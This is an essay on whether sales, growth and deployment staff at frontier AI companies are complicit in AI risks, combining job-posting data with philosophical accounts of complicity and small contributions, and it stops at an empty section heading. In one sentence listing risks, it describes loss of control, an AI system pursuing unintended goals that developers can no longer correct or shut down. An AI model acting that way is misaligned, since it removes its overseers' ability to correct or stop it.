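# Are product, growth and sales staff at AI companies complicit in the risks of the models their revenue pays for?

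## What commercial staff do and what they are accused of

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their commercial staff work in product, growth, marketing, sales and customer deployment. They find customers, plan launches, test what makes users subscribe, and help client firms put the models to work. They are accused of sharing responsibility for the dangers of frontier AI because the money they bring in helps pay for the next, stronger model. Capabilities staff, the researchers and engineers who make models more capable, face the same accusation more directly.

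An account executive is a salesperson who handles corporate clients. Anthropic's *Enterprise Account Executive, Tech* (2026), a job advertisement from August, gives a fair picture of her work. She finds the right people at a prospective customer, teaches them about large language models, closes the deal and stays with the customer until launch. She has a revenue quota and earns between $290,000 and $380,000 a year, including commission, if she hits her targets. Anthropic asks applicants for at least five years of enterprise sales experience. Suppose she has never trained a model, which the advertisement does not ask about.

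The charge against her has four premises:

1. **Funding.** Her sales pay for the training of stronger models, or they attract investors who pay for it.
2. **Risk.** Larger training runs raise serious risks for the public, and the companies have no adequate justification for imposing them.
3. **Knowledge.** She knows where the money goes and what the risks are, or she should know.
4. **Complicity.** Anyone who knowingly contributes to a wrongful risk is complicit in it, even if somebody else creates the risk.

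If all four hold, she is complicit, which means that she bears responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The company commits that wrong, called the principal wrong, by training ever stronger models and so exposing people to unjustified danger. The danger must be unjustified because surgeons and airlines also impose serious risks, and nobody calls the hospital's receptionist complicit. Establishing the risk premise therefore requires showing both that frontier training is dangerous and that the danger is unjustified.

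The closest published version of the charge is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards very powerful AI. Some do so directly, through research and engineering, and others indirectly, by promoting products, courting investors or making the company more successful. Faster progress leaves everyone less time to reduce the risks. This claim is about effects, so judging an account executive complicit also requires a premise about when contributing to harm makes someone complicit, and philosophers disagree about how much a small, indirect contribution counts.

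Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Company accounts can show how much customer revenue is left for training after the cost of serving customers, and funding records can help to show whether investors would have paid for the training anyway. Financial records can't settle the risk premise, but case reports of product decisions can show whether commercial aims made particular releases less careful. Testimony from insiders can show what commercial staff know or could easily find out. The complicity premise is mainly a question for moral philosophy. Psychology experiments on blame are also relevant, but they measure how people judge indirect contributors, and those judgments may be wrong.

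### From a sale to a training run

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Many specialised chips process a very large amount of text and other data, and adjust the model's internal numbers step by step to improve its outputs. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Each answer uses computing power, so the cost of inference rises with sales, while the cost of a completed training run stays the same however many customers the company gains. Researchers also run many experiments before they commit to a large training run. The computing power used for experiments and training, but not for serving customers, is usually called R&D compute.

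This matters for the charge because only part of what a customer pays is available to fund the next model. Some of it covers the inference the customer uses, and the rest may go to R&D compute, salaries or advertising, or stay in the bank. *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total does not show how much went into training.

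Commercial work can also help fund training by attracting investment. 80,000 Hours grants that fine-tuning (further training to shape an existing model) and building applications do less to advance the next generation of models than greater scale, better data and better algorithms do. But this work makes for good products, which draw investment that can pay for faster fundamental progress. A signed contract could have the same effect, since a company can show it to investors as evidence of demand. So the account executive may contribute to training even in a year when her company spends all its revenue on inference.

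### The jobs

Commercial jobs differ in how close staff are to the model and how much they can decide. Marketing staff work at some distance from it. Anthropic's *Product Marketing Manager, Claude Code* describes a job marketing the company's coding agent, which writes and edits software for developers. The manager runs each launch from the first discussions with engineers to the analysis afterwards, and writes the messages for different kinds of developer. She also tracks rival coding assistants and prepares "battle cards" for the sales team, short briefings on how the product compares with its competitors.

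Sales staff have more influence over terms. The duties in Anthropic's *Enterprise Account Executive, Industries*, a version of the sales job focused on particular sectors, include a say in pricing strategy. The account executive may also "sell on the product roadmap", which means winning a customer partly with features that do not exist yet, while taking care to set expectations. Once a customer has signed on that basis, the company has one more reason to ship on schedule.

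A product manager decides what a team should build and in what order. Growth teams try to increase the number of users and how much they pay. Anthropic's advertisement for *Product Manager, Claude Code Growth* lists the goals as acquisition, monetization, retention and virality. Growth engineers do much of the technical work. Anthropic has sought engineers for Claude.ai to run A/B tests, in which the company shows two versions of a screen or feature to different groups of users and compares the results. The tests cover how new users get started, which features they take up and whether they subscribe. The Claude Code growth manager must also "balance rapid iteration with our commitment to AI safety and ethics". Anthropic does not explain in the advertisement who decides when the two conflict.

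The engineers who fit the model into a customer's business, known in the industry as forward deployed engineers, work closest to the model. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* describes a job far from ordinary selling. The engineer works alongside the customer's technical staff, travels up to half the time, designs a system around the model, writes production code and takes the system from prototype to daily use. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* places her with hospitals and insurers, where the systems enter clinical work. OpenAI judges her partly by whether customers use what she built, and partly by feedback from the field that changes the company's plans for both its products and its models.

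That last measure complicates the charge, because the four premises concern only the money that commercial staff bring in. Some of these staff also find out where a model fails at valuable work, and the research team can then train the next one to do better. Account executives pass customers' wishes on to product teams too, though sales calls affect training less directly. A forward deployed engineer's job is close to capabilities work, so someone who thinks capabilities work is wrong has a reason to object to the job that does not depend on revenue. The advertisements are weak evidence of how often this happens, because companies write them to attract applicants and a promise of influence over the roadmap helps to do that.

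Job titles also don't neatly separate commercial staff from others. In mid-2026 OpenAI's careers page listed 723 openings. Of these, 29 were for account directors, with territories ranging from insurance in New York to start-ups in San Francisco. The page also listed posts for researchers in training and in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Product management had openings for shopping and self-serve business growth, but also for biological safety and safety measurement. A product manager who works on safeguards against biological misuse is commercial staff on an organisation chart, but doesn't belong in that group for the purposes of this argument.

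### How much of the hiring is commercial

The best public figures on the balance between selling and research come from *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI that compared the leading companies' open roles in early March 2026 with those of a year before. The industry uses "go-to-market" to mean sales and the jobs around it. Adoption roles, such as forward deployed engineers and solutions architects, are the technical part of that group.

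| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Adoption roles, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Adoption roles, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Go-to-market was the largest category of job openings at both companies. About three in five of those openings at OpenAI, and about one in three at Anthropic, were for adoption roles. Denain and Hutcheson take the growth in adoption roles as a sign that customers struggle to make full use of what they buy. If they are right, the people who sell and install the models make a real difference to revenue. That gives some support to the funding premise's step from staff to sales, but not to its step from sales to training.

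Job postings are an unreliable guide to headcount, because a team with twenty openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Research's share of postings could fall even while the research staff grew, if sales grew faster. Postings also miss some sellers. Google DeepMind's postings show little about sales because Google's existing sales force handles its Gemini models. Most of the people whose work brings in money for Gemini are outside the laboratory that develops it, so a charge based on revenue has to cover more than the laboratory's own staff.

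Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to its registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The total does not separate sales staff from researchers, but it implies that more than four in five employees had joined in under two years, so the mix of recent hires has probably shaped the workforce more than it would at an older firm.

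### The risks, and who denies that they make the work wrong

Critics of frontier training cite three dangers most often. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Misuse means that people use a model to cause harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Concentration of power means that whoever controls the strongest systems, whether a company, a government or a small group within one, gains lasting power over everyone else. Critics argue that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which can do more damage in each of these ways.

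The companies acknowledge that dangers exist. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic recruits specialists in sensitive fields to test its models for harmful knowledge before release. Anthropic also advertises for sales staff who "feel strongly about ensuring frontier AI systems are developed safely". An account executive who answered that advertisement would have known that safety was a concern. But her employer's account of the danger may be mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering only briefly mentions existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He also found that the core business plan was to build AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A salesperson who relied on the prospectus would learn more about what her company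 intends to build than about why some people fear it.

Many people in the industry reject the risk premise. Some think the dangers are overblown. 80,000 Hours named Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as a prominent sceptic, and Axios noted that Anthropic has drawn more criticism than any other AI laboratory for being too "doomsday". Others accept that the dangers are serious but deny that this makes building frontier models wrong. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A common defence is that someone will build these systems anyway, and that a careful company at the front can set safety standards, study the strongest models and warn governments. 80,000 Hours says that if a company really did act this responsibly, boosting it would be very helpful, even in a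 job with no connection to safety. On that view, the account executive's sales count in her favour because they fund the company's models.

OpenAI has made a separate case for speed. If companies release AI products as they develop them, society can adapt gradually instead of facing a very powerful system all at once. A related argument is that a slowdown now could let unused computing power accumulate, so that later progress comes faster and leaves less time to react. 80,000 Hours thought OpenAI had undermined its own case, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also pursuing large ventures to expand the supply of computing power. As 80,000 Hours observed, this is a reason to doubt Altman's sincerity, but it doesn't refute the argument for gradual release. An employee may also sincerely accept such an argument and be mistaken. She would then know the facts that the knowledge premise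 requires without believing that she was contributing to a wrong. Whether her mistake excuses her depends partly on how carefully she formed her view.

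## Philosophical accounts of complicity and of small contributions

### A wrong for someone to contribute to

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, require a causal contribution, or at least a potentially causal one. But philosophers agree that a helper can't be complicit, however much she helped, unless somebody else has done wrong. A theory of complicity therefore can't show that frontier training is wrong, only what follows for the staff if it is.

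A case without AI makes the theories easier to compare. A bookkeeper works at a varnish factory that pours its used solvent into a river because a waste contractor would charge more. A town downstream drinks the water. The bookkeeper has never been near the outflow pipe. She sends invoices, chases customers who pay late, and prepares the accounts that the bank reads before it lends. She knows about the dumping because the contractor's bills stopped arriving last spring. The money she collects pays for wages and raw materials, and will soon pay for a second production line, which will double the solvent going into the river.

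If the river breaks the solvent down within a few metres and nobody is worse off, the factory has done no wrong and the bookkeeper is no accomplice, even if she believes she is. An excuse for the factory would not clear her in the same way. If gangsters threatened the plant manager's family to make him dump the solvent, he still did wrong, though few people would blame him, and anyone who willingly helped can still be complicit.

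*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013), the book that the précis summarises, contains a similar case. Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam deserves more blame, because Jim acted under duress. Lepora and Goodin conclude that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, not on the guilt of the person who commits it. Executives who sincerely misjudge a danger could therefore have an excuse that some of their staff lack.

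The factory may also never make anyone ill. Suppose the solvent has a 2% chance each year of poisoning the town's water. In most years nothing happens, but the residents have a complaint every year because the factory exposes them to a danger it has no right to impose. *Analysing complicity in risk* (2008) offers a reason to speak of complicity in such cases. When a risk makes people angry and not just afraid, at least one of them thinks imposing it is wrong, and it then makes sense to ask who was involved in producing it. That person may be mistaken, though, so anger doesn't prove that the risk is wrongful.

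Lepora and Goodin's approach suits risks well, because they judge a contribution by what the contributor could have expected when she acted, so the bookkeeper's conduct is no better if the town happens to escape harm. The 2% chance that the dumping poisons the town helps determine how bad the factory's wrong is. The chance that her work keeps the dumping going is a different probability, and it helps determine how much she contributes to that wrong. The gravity of the risk and the size of her contribution should therefore be judged separately.

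### Taking part in a joint project

*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a report of a talk by the legal philosopher, sets out two common-sense assumptions about responsibility. A person is accountable for a harm only if their actions made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. When a large group does something terrible, often no member meets either condition, so common sense seems to excuse a member such as the bookkeeper.

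Kutz's central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, when hundreds of planes set off a firestorm that killed 35,000 people, by the figure Lepora and Goodin use. The city would have burned much the same if any one crew had stayed home sick. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), Kutz nevertheless holds every participant accountable for the firestorm. Each airman had what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do his part in something the group was doing together. Kutz thinks this is enough to attribute the firebombing to each airman individually, whatever difference his own bombs made. He calls participation a threshold condition, meaning that it makes a person answerable, but the response he deserves depends on further facts.

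The bookkeeper intends to do her part in running the factory. Whether she also intends to do her part in polluting the river depends on how one describes the project, and Kutz's account is weakest here. If the project is "making varnish", she and the canteen cook both take part in it, but the pollution looks like something the managers added. If it is "making varnish cheaply by dumping the solvent", she may not have joined it, since she would do the same work if the waste contractor came back. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, finds Kutz's principle an attractive starting point but argues for expanding it. Expanding it to everyone who knowingly takes part would include the bookkeeper, and also the cook if he knows about the dumping.

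Lepora and Goodin make two objections to the Dresden example, and both weaken its bearing on office staff. They doubt that the crews made no difference, since in an ordinary raid one plane's bombs would kill some people who would have survived all the other planes' bombs. They also say that the pilots' actions together made up the firebombing, so the pilots were committing the wrong themselves rather than contributing to somebody else's. The bookkeeper is more like a clerk who pays the crews' wages, so one can accept everything Kutz says about the crews and still be unsure about her.

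*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers an alternative to Kutz's account that focuses on professional roles. A person may be complicit because her role depends on the principles that make up the organisation she works in. Whether she is complicit then depends largely on how closely her job is tied to the wrongful policy. If a company wrongfully dumps waste, its bookkeeper could do much the same work at a hospital, but the job of scheduling the night-time discharges would not exist without the dumping.

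### Making a difference through someone else

John Gardner, who taught legal philosophy at Oxford, kept the requirement, which Kutz gives up, that an accomplice must make a difference. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous person may have to let the lie come into the world, but not through him. Gardner concluded that a wrong can't come into the world through someone who has no effect on it, so he found it puzzling to read the remark, as people naturally do, as a duty to stay out of a wrong that will happen anyway. He held that wrongdoers and their accomplices both make a difference to the world, and that accomplices make theirs through what the wrongdoer does.

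Gardner illustrated the distinction with two cases. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food kills the child, whereas a parent who fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the child does not, though he may be complicit in the killing. In the poisoning case, any contribution the parent makes to the death is through another person's act of killing. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper does not pollute the river, because any effect she has on it is through the managers who decide to dump the solvent, or through the company as a whole, since Gardner allowed that a group can be the wrongdoer and its members the accomplices.

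On this view, an accomplice must actually help, but the help doesn't have to be necessary. If I lend a burglar tools and she uses them to break into a house, I am complicit even if she could have got in another way. If she leaves the tools in her van, I have only tried to help, which may be wrong but is not complicity. Similarly, if all the factory's customers pay automatically and the bookkeeper's reminders go straight into their junk mail, she has not assisted anyone. Kutz would have more trouble clearing her of complicity, because she has done her part with the same intention as before.

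The unnecessary tools are a problem for Gardner because the householder loses the same silver whether or not I lend them, so my help seems to make no difference. Gardner answered that I have added a burglary to which I contributed and subtracted one to which I would not have contributed. He held that the two do not cancel out, because I have to answer for the burglary I helped with and not for one that somebody else would have carried out alone. This is the weakest step in his account, because if a burglary with borrowed tools is a separate wrong from the same burglary without them, any help the wrongdoer uses automatically makes a difference. Kutz (2007), replying to Gardner, pointed out that the principal's wrong would often have occurred with or without the accomplice. Gardner's requirement that assistance must actually help the wrongdoer survives, but it is harder to apply to money than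 to a crowbar.

The bookkeeper might say that somebody else would do her job if she left. Gardner would accept this only if she took the job to keep a worse person out of it. Similarly, an arms dealer can't excuse his sales by pointing to rivals he never meant to stop.

Gardner also thought people can be complicit by doing nothing, so the bookkeeper may be more complicit on his view than she expects. He held that preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, and that someone who fails to prevent a wrong can therefore be an accomplice to it. He limited this on practical grounds, because people usually control their own conduct better than they can police other people's, and their ability to intervene depends on things like what they know and their relationship to the wrongdoer. The bookkeeper saw the contractor's bills stop and could send copies of the ledger to the environmental regulator,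 which is more than almost anyone else in the town could do.

### Knowing contribution, by degrees

Lepora and Goodin ask for less than Kutz in one respect and less than Gardner in another. A person is complicit, in their account, if three things are true:

- she contributes to someone else's wrong, and does so neither involuntarily nor by accident;
- she knows that she is contributing, or her ignorance is her own fault;
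- she knows that the other person's act is wrong, or her ignorance of that is her own fault.

To be complicit, a contributor need not share the wrongdoer's aims or join the project. Lepora and Goodin think that Kutz conflates participating in a project, which a person does from inside it, with contributing to it, which she can do from outside. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Someone who signs a cheque, knowing that the recipient will spend it on weapons and kill people, must intend to sign the cheque but need not intend the killing. The bookkeeper is in a similar position, so her complicity doesn't depend on whether the project she shared in was making varnish or polluting. It is enough that her contribution could have been decisive when she made it, even if it turned out not to matter.

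This makes it easy to be complicit, and so most of the moral work falls to degrees. Lepora and Goodin say that blame for an act of complicity depends on how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her act, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the relation as an equation:

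**CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)**

CB is complicit blameworthiness, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness of the principal wrong, CF the contribution factor and SP the shared purpose. RF depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew the act was wrong. If any of these is wholly missing, and any ignorance is not her own fault, both RF and CB are zero.

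The contribution factor has several parts, of which centrality is the most exact. Centrality is the proportion of possible ways the wrong could come about in which this person's act is necessary, with each way weighted by its probability. For example, the factory might pay for another year of dumping in one of three ways. There is a 70% chance that the bank lends enough, a 20% chance that the owner covers the shortfall, and a 10% chance that the factory survives only on late payments that the bookkeeper chases. Her work is necessary only in the last case, so its centrality is 0.1.

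Complicity also depends on proximity, which Lepora and Goodin measure by how many chance events and free choices stand between a contribution and the wrong, because each makes it less certain that the wrong will follow. They also ask whether the contribution is reversible, and whether the person helped make the plan or only followed it. But following someone else's plan is not a complete defence. A scientist who does a technical job on a nuclear bomb, purely for pay and to someone else's specification, is still complicit in making it.

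To make the equation easier to judge, I use scores from 0 to 1. They are invented, so only the comparisons matter.

| Person | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who designed the outflow pipe | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Bookkeeper who works for her wages | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Bookkeeper who also wants the dumping to continue | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.264 |
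| Bookkeeper who works under threat of violence | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The engineer is twelve times as blameworthy as the ordinary bookkeeper, entirely because of the contribution factor. A moderate degree of shared purpose makes the bookkeeper eleven times as blameworthy as before, almost level with the engineer, even though she has done no more harm to the river.

Most of this fits the text of the book. Lepora and Goodin say that there is no blame without responsibility, that a contributor can deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, and that sharing it is worse. But the second half of the equation leaves out the badness of the wrong. If the factory only drops a little litter, so that BF falls from 0.6 to 0.01, the bookkeeper who wants the dumping to continue still scores 0.240, compared with 0.264 when the factory risks a town's water. This is hard to reconcile with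 Lepora and Goodin's own principle that the badness of contributing derives from the badness of the wrong. One repair is to multiply shared purpose by badness too. Another is to score a purpose partly by how evil it is, which requires asking what the factory's purpose was. The managers' aim was to save money, not to poison anyone, and a bookkeeper who hopes for a bonus may share only that aim.

The responsibility factor (RF) rules out complicity where there is no principal wrong, even though the same gap would otherwise let a positive SP produce blame with BF at zero. Nobody can know that an innocent act is wrong, or be at fault for failing to know it, so RF is zero. Both halves of the equation are multiplied by RF, so they are zero too.

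Even a high score does not mean that the person should have acted differently. Lepora and Goodin call this blame *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against her but other considerations may outweigh it. Their main real case is the aid given to Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. The forces that had carried out the genocide controlled many of the camps, stole supplies and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies knew or should have known this, and their help strengthened the killers' hold. Lepora and Goodin judge the agencies complicit but think some of their work was still right, such as the medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic. Gardner instead considered at least some justifications before classing people as accomplices. A bookkeeper who stays in her job to collect evidence for the regulator is complicit with good reason on Lepora and Goodin's account, but perhaps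 not complicit at all on Gardner's.

*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce on Healthcare Delivery?* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework to a doctor at a commercial fertility clinic whose board encourages the routine use of extra treatments with little evidence behind them. The paper rates the doctor's contribution as significant because the clinic can't provide most of these treatments without a doctor. It describes a colleague who never offers the treatments but keeps quiet about their use as acquiescent, not complicit, though he still has some responsibility to act. The factory's bookkeeper falls between these two doctors, because she contributes but the factory could replace her with software.

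*Digital complicity* (2018) comes closer to sales and growth work. The essay examines Facebook's part in spreading misinformation and quotes Chamath Palihapitiya, formerly its vice-president for user growth, who spoke of "tremendous guilt" and admitted that he and his colleagues half knew something bad could happen. The essay does not treat every Facebook employee as a party to one collective wrong, as one might treat the members of a firing squad. Each employee needs a separate assessment, and the hardest part is deciding whether that person made a difference, or might have in some plausible course of events. The verdict on Palihapitiya therefore remains open despite his role and his regret, since his admission is good evidence of what he knew but little evidence of what effect he had.

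### Formal and material cooperation

Theologians were grading the responsibility of helpers long before any of these books were written. *Digital complicity* quotes a list of nine ways to share responsibility for a theft, from commanding it to keeping silent about it. The essay credits Aristotle, but the list comes from Thomas Aquinas, who was asking in the thirteenth century who besides the thief must compensate the victim. Later Catholic theologians, above all Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century, worked out the distinctions that Catholic hospitals and ethicists still use.

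Formal cooperation means helping a wrongdoer while sharing his wrongful intention, and the tradition always forbids it. Material cooperation means helping without sharing that intention. It may be permissible if the helper's own act is not wrong in itself and she has a good enough reason. She needs a stronger reason if the wrong is graver, or if her help is proximate (close to the wrongful act) rather than remote. The engineer who designs the outflow pipe is a proximate cooperator and would need a very serious reason. The bookkeeper's cooperation is material and remote, so the need to support her family might well be enough. If she kept the books because she wanted the solvent in the river, her cooperation would be formal and no reason could justify it.

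Mellema (2016) argues in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that a person must perform a contributing action to count as an accomplice, and that performing one is always blameworthy. This view is stricter than that of the older theological tradition, which would consider the bookkeeper's reasons before calling the action blameworthy.

Lepora and Goodin argue that remoteness excuses because a longer chain usually has more places where it can break, which makes it less certain that the contribution will lead to harm. If that is the only reason, remoteness should excuse very little when the chain is long but reliable. For example, every month without fail, the bookkeeper's invoice leads to a payment, the payment goes into a bank account, and the account covers the wages of the man who opens the valve.

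*Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* argues that a person is no less to blame for a harm merely because it came about through someone else's free choice. It compares two killings. In one, Stringer brings about Mouzone's death through the free act of a third man, Omar. In the other, Stringer shoots Mouzone with a handgun. According to the paper, Omar's involvement makes a second person guilty but does not in itself reduce Stringer's blame. This is a strong argument against the idea that the bookkeeper is blameless merely because managers make the decisions. But Stringer wants Mouzone dead, while the bookkeeper only foresees what the managers will do. Showing that she is as responsible for their choices as Stringer is for Omar's would take a further argument.

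### When one person's share is tiny

Gardner, like Lepora and Goodin, requires some causal contribution, even if only a potential one. The bookkeeper may answer that one more paid invoice has no effect on the river. Derek Parfit gives the best-known case against this kind of reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim. Every day each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it obvious that they all still act wrongly, and concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

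Kagan (2011) gives a version with factories in *Do I Make a Difference?*, which grew out of Parfit's discussion. Thousands of factories release toxins from chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Together the toxins make many people ill, but one molecule more or less changes nobody's health, so each owner can say that his own pollution does no harm. This is awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because the pollution is objectionable precisely for its results.

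Kagan rejects, as creative bookkeeping, the idea of dividing the harm equally and assigning each of *n* polluters 1/*n* of it. Someone can belong to a group that brings about a disaster and still have had no effect on it, in which case his "share" doesn't measure anything he caused. The same objection applies to firms. Dividing the pollution equally among a factory's employees, or in proportion to the income each collected for it, doesn't show what effect the bookkeeper had on the river.

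Kagan thinks instead that each act really does carry some expected harm, which means the harm it might do multiplied by the chance that it does it. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, quotes his main illustration. A shop sells chickens from a factory farm. Most purchases change nothing, but every so often a sale prompts the shop to order more. If it takes *T* sales to trigger an order of *T* chickens, each customer has a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* chickens to suffer:

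(1/*T*) × *T* = 1

With boxes of 25, for instance, one purchase in every 25 adds 25 chickens and the rest add none, so each customer should expect to add one chicken, and the same is true for any box size. Alastair Norcross applied this reasoning to an entire industry. He supposed that Americans eat 25 chickens each a year and that producers cut back whenever 10,000 people give up chicken. Each person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds, which has the same expected value as sparing 25 for certain.

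Parfit (1981) had used elections to defend the principle behind this, that a tiny chance should not be ignored when the stakes are large enough to offset it. On one estimate, a single vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit every American, the expected benefit of a vote is the average benefit multiplied by the population and divided by 100 million. With the 230 million Americans of the time, that was 2.3 times the average citizen's benefit, less the trouble of voting.

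Budolfson objects that the chance of one purchase changing production may be far smaller than Kagan's arithmetic requires. In his example, Richard prints paper T-shirts and for years has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells what is left to a neighbour who burns it in a stove. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. One extra purchase therefore causes 5,000 extra shirts only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sell that month. For a purchase to add one shirt on average, the chance of this would have to be 1 in 5,000, and Richard's sales history shows that it is much lower.

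How much lower depends on how sales vary. If they follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance is about 1 in 80 billion, and the purchase adds about 0.00000006 of a shirt, because the unsold stock almost always covers one more sale. If sales instead varied around 18,000, the same calculation would give each buyer an expected effect of about four shirts, well above the average. Kagan gets his figure of one by assuming that the shop is equally likely to be at any point between one order and the next. That is sensible for a shopper who knows nothing about the shop's stock, but it does not hold for every business.

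Budolfson is right that no general argument can guarantee Kagan's result. But he points out that his own case has an odd consequence. If only expected effects counted, farmers could make their customers innocent by behaving worse, deliberately breeding and wasting more animals until no individual purchase made any difference.

His example also concerns one person who buys one shirt, whereas someone whose job is to sell can have a much larger effect. With the same bell curve, a dealer who buys 3,001 of Richard's shirts has about an even chance of triggering the larger print run, and so should expect to add about 2,500 shirts, or 0.83 for every shirt he buys. A buffer that absorbs a single customer's purchase may absorb little of a dealer's. The bookkeeper sends out several thousand invoices a year, so judging her job by the effect of one of them would be misleading.

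A buffer can also sit at different points in the chain. Budolfson argues that a shopper's purchase makes no difference to the farm's revenue, because the supply chain absorbs the effect before it reaches the farm. If so, the shopper doesn't even benefit the wrongdoer. The bookkeeper can't make this argument, since every invoice a customer pays puts money into the factory's account. Any buffer lies further on, between the account and the second production line. The factory may have to buy the whole line for a million pounds or not at all, and the bank may be willing to lend whatever is missing. Whether AI companies have a similar buffer depends on how large the increments are in which they buy computing capacity, and on who would cover a shortfall.

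The philosopher Julia Nefsky questions Kagan and Budolfson's shared assumption that an act can matter to an outcome only if it has some chance of changing it. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. In another of Parfit's cases, many people each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among a large number of wounded men in the desert. No man will notice his tiny fraction of one extra pint, but on her view each pint helps as long as the men might still go thirsty because too few people pour. Her condition for helping is that the act could be part of what causes the outcome and is not superfluous. An act is superfluous unless, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to come about at least partly because too few people act that way.

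By this test, the bookkeeper helps to keep the factory running if it might otherwise close for lack of money, even if her own invoices never determine whether it closes. The weak point is the word "possibility", because almost any firm could run out of money, and a loose reading would therefore make nearly every contribution count. A strict reading would require a serious chance of failure, which brings back some of the probability estimates that Nefsky's account was meant to avoid. Nefsky's condition also concerns whether a person has a reason to act or refrain, not how strong that reason is or how much blame someone deserves for ignoring it.

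### Which accounts excuse a remote funder

The accounts differ most clearly when the wrongdoer may not need the money. Suppose the varnish factory has a rich parent company that has promised to cover any losses for the next ten years. The factory would probably dump just as much solvent if its customers never paid.

This changes nothing for Kutz, because his account does not depend on what difference the bookkeeper made. He can excuse her only if the dumping was not part of what she joined in doing. Gardner would need to know where the customers' money went. If it paid for the solvent and the wages of the man at the valve, the bookkeeper helped with the dumping, even though the parent company would otherwise have paid. If it went into the pension fund and the parent company paid for everything at the plant, collecting it did not help with the dumping. But firms often keep their money in one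 account, and then there may be no fact about whose money paid for what. Gardner's theory has no obvious way to handle this, which is a serious gap for any charge of complicity based on revenue.

Lepora and Goodin can answer without tracing the money. If there is a 5% chance that the parent company will break its promise and leave the factory dependent on what the bookkeeper collects, her centrality is about 0.05. They would call her complicit to a small degree and then ask whether anything justified her complicity. Kagan and Budolfson could agree here, since an unreliable buffer greatly reduces her expected effect but does not remove it. If the parent company were perfectly reliable, her expected effect would be zero, her contribution would be superfluous in Nefsky's sense, and only Kutz would still have a clear ground for holding her to account. In either case, the theologians would call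 her a remote material cooperator and would probably accept her wages as sufficient reason to cooperate, provided that she did not share the managers' aims.

When a contribution really is surplus, the other contributors' guilt may matter too. *Being implicated*, a paper about when people should feel guilt or anger over an outcome, describes a lake whose fish die from a toxic paint solvent. A large group poured in enough to kill the fish many times over, after a normally reliable source told them it was harmless. Adam poured in a little as well, but he knew it was toxic. The paper argues that anger at Adam's recklessness is fitting but anger at him over the dead fish is not, though it would be if the others had also been culpable. By analogy, a bookkeeper whose surplus help goes to managers with good reason to think the solvent safe must answer for her indifference to the river but not for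 a poisoning. If the managers know what she knows, she may have to answer for the poisoning as well.

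## Company accounts: how much customer revenue reaches training

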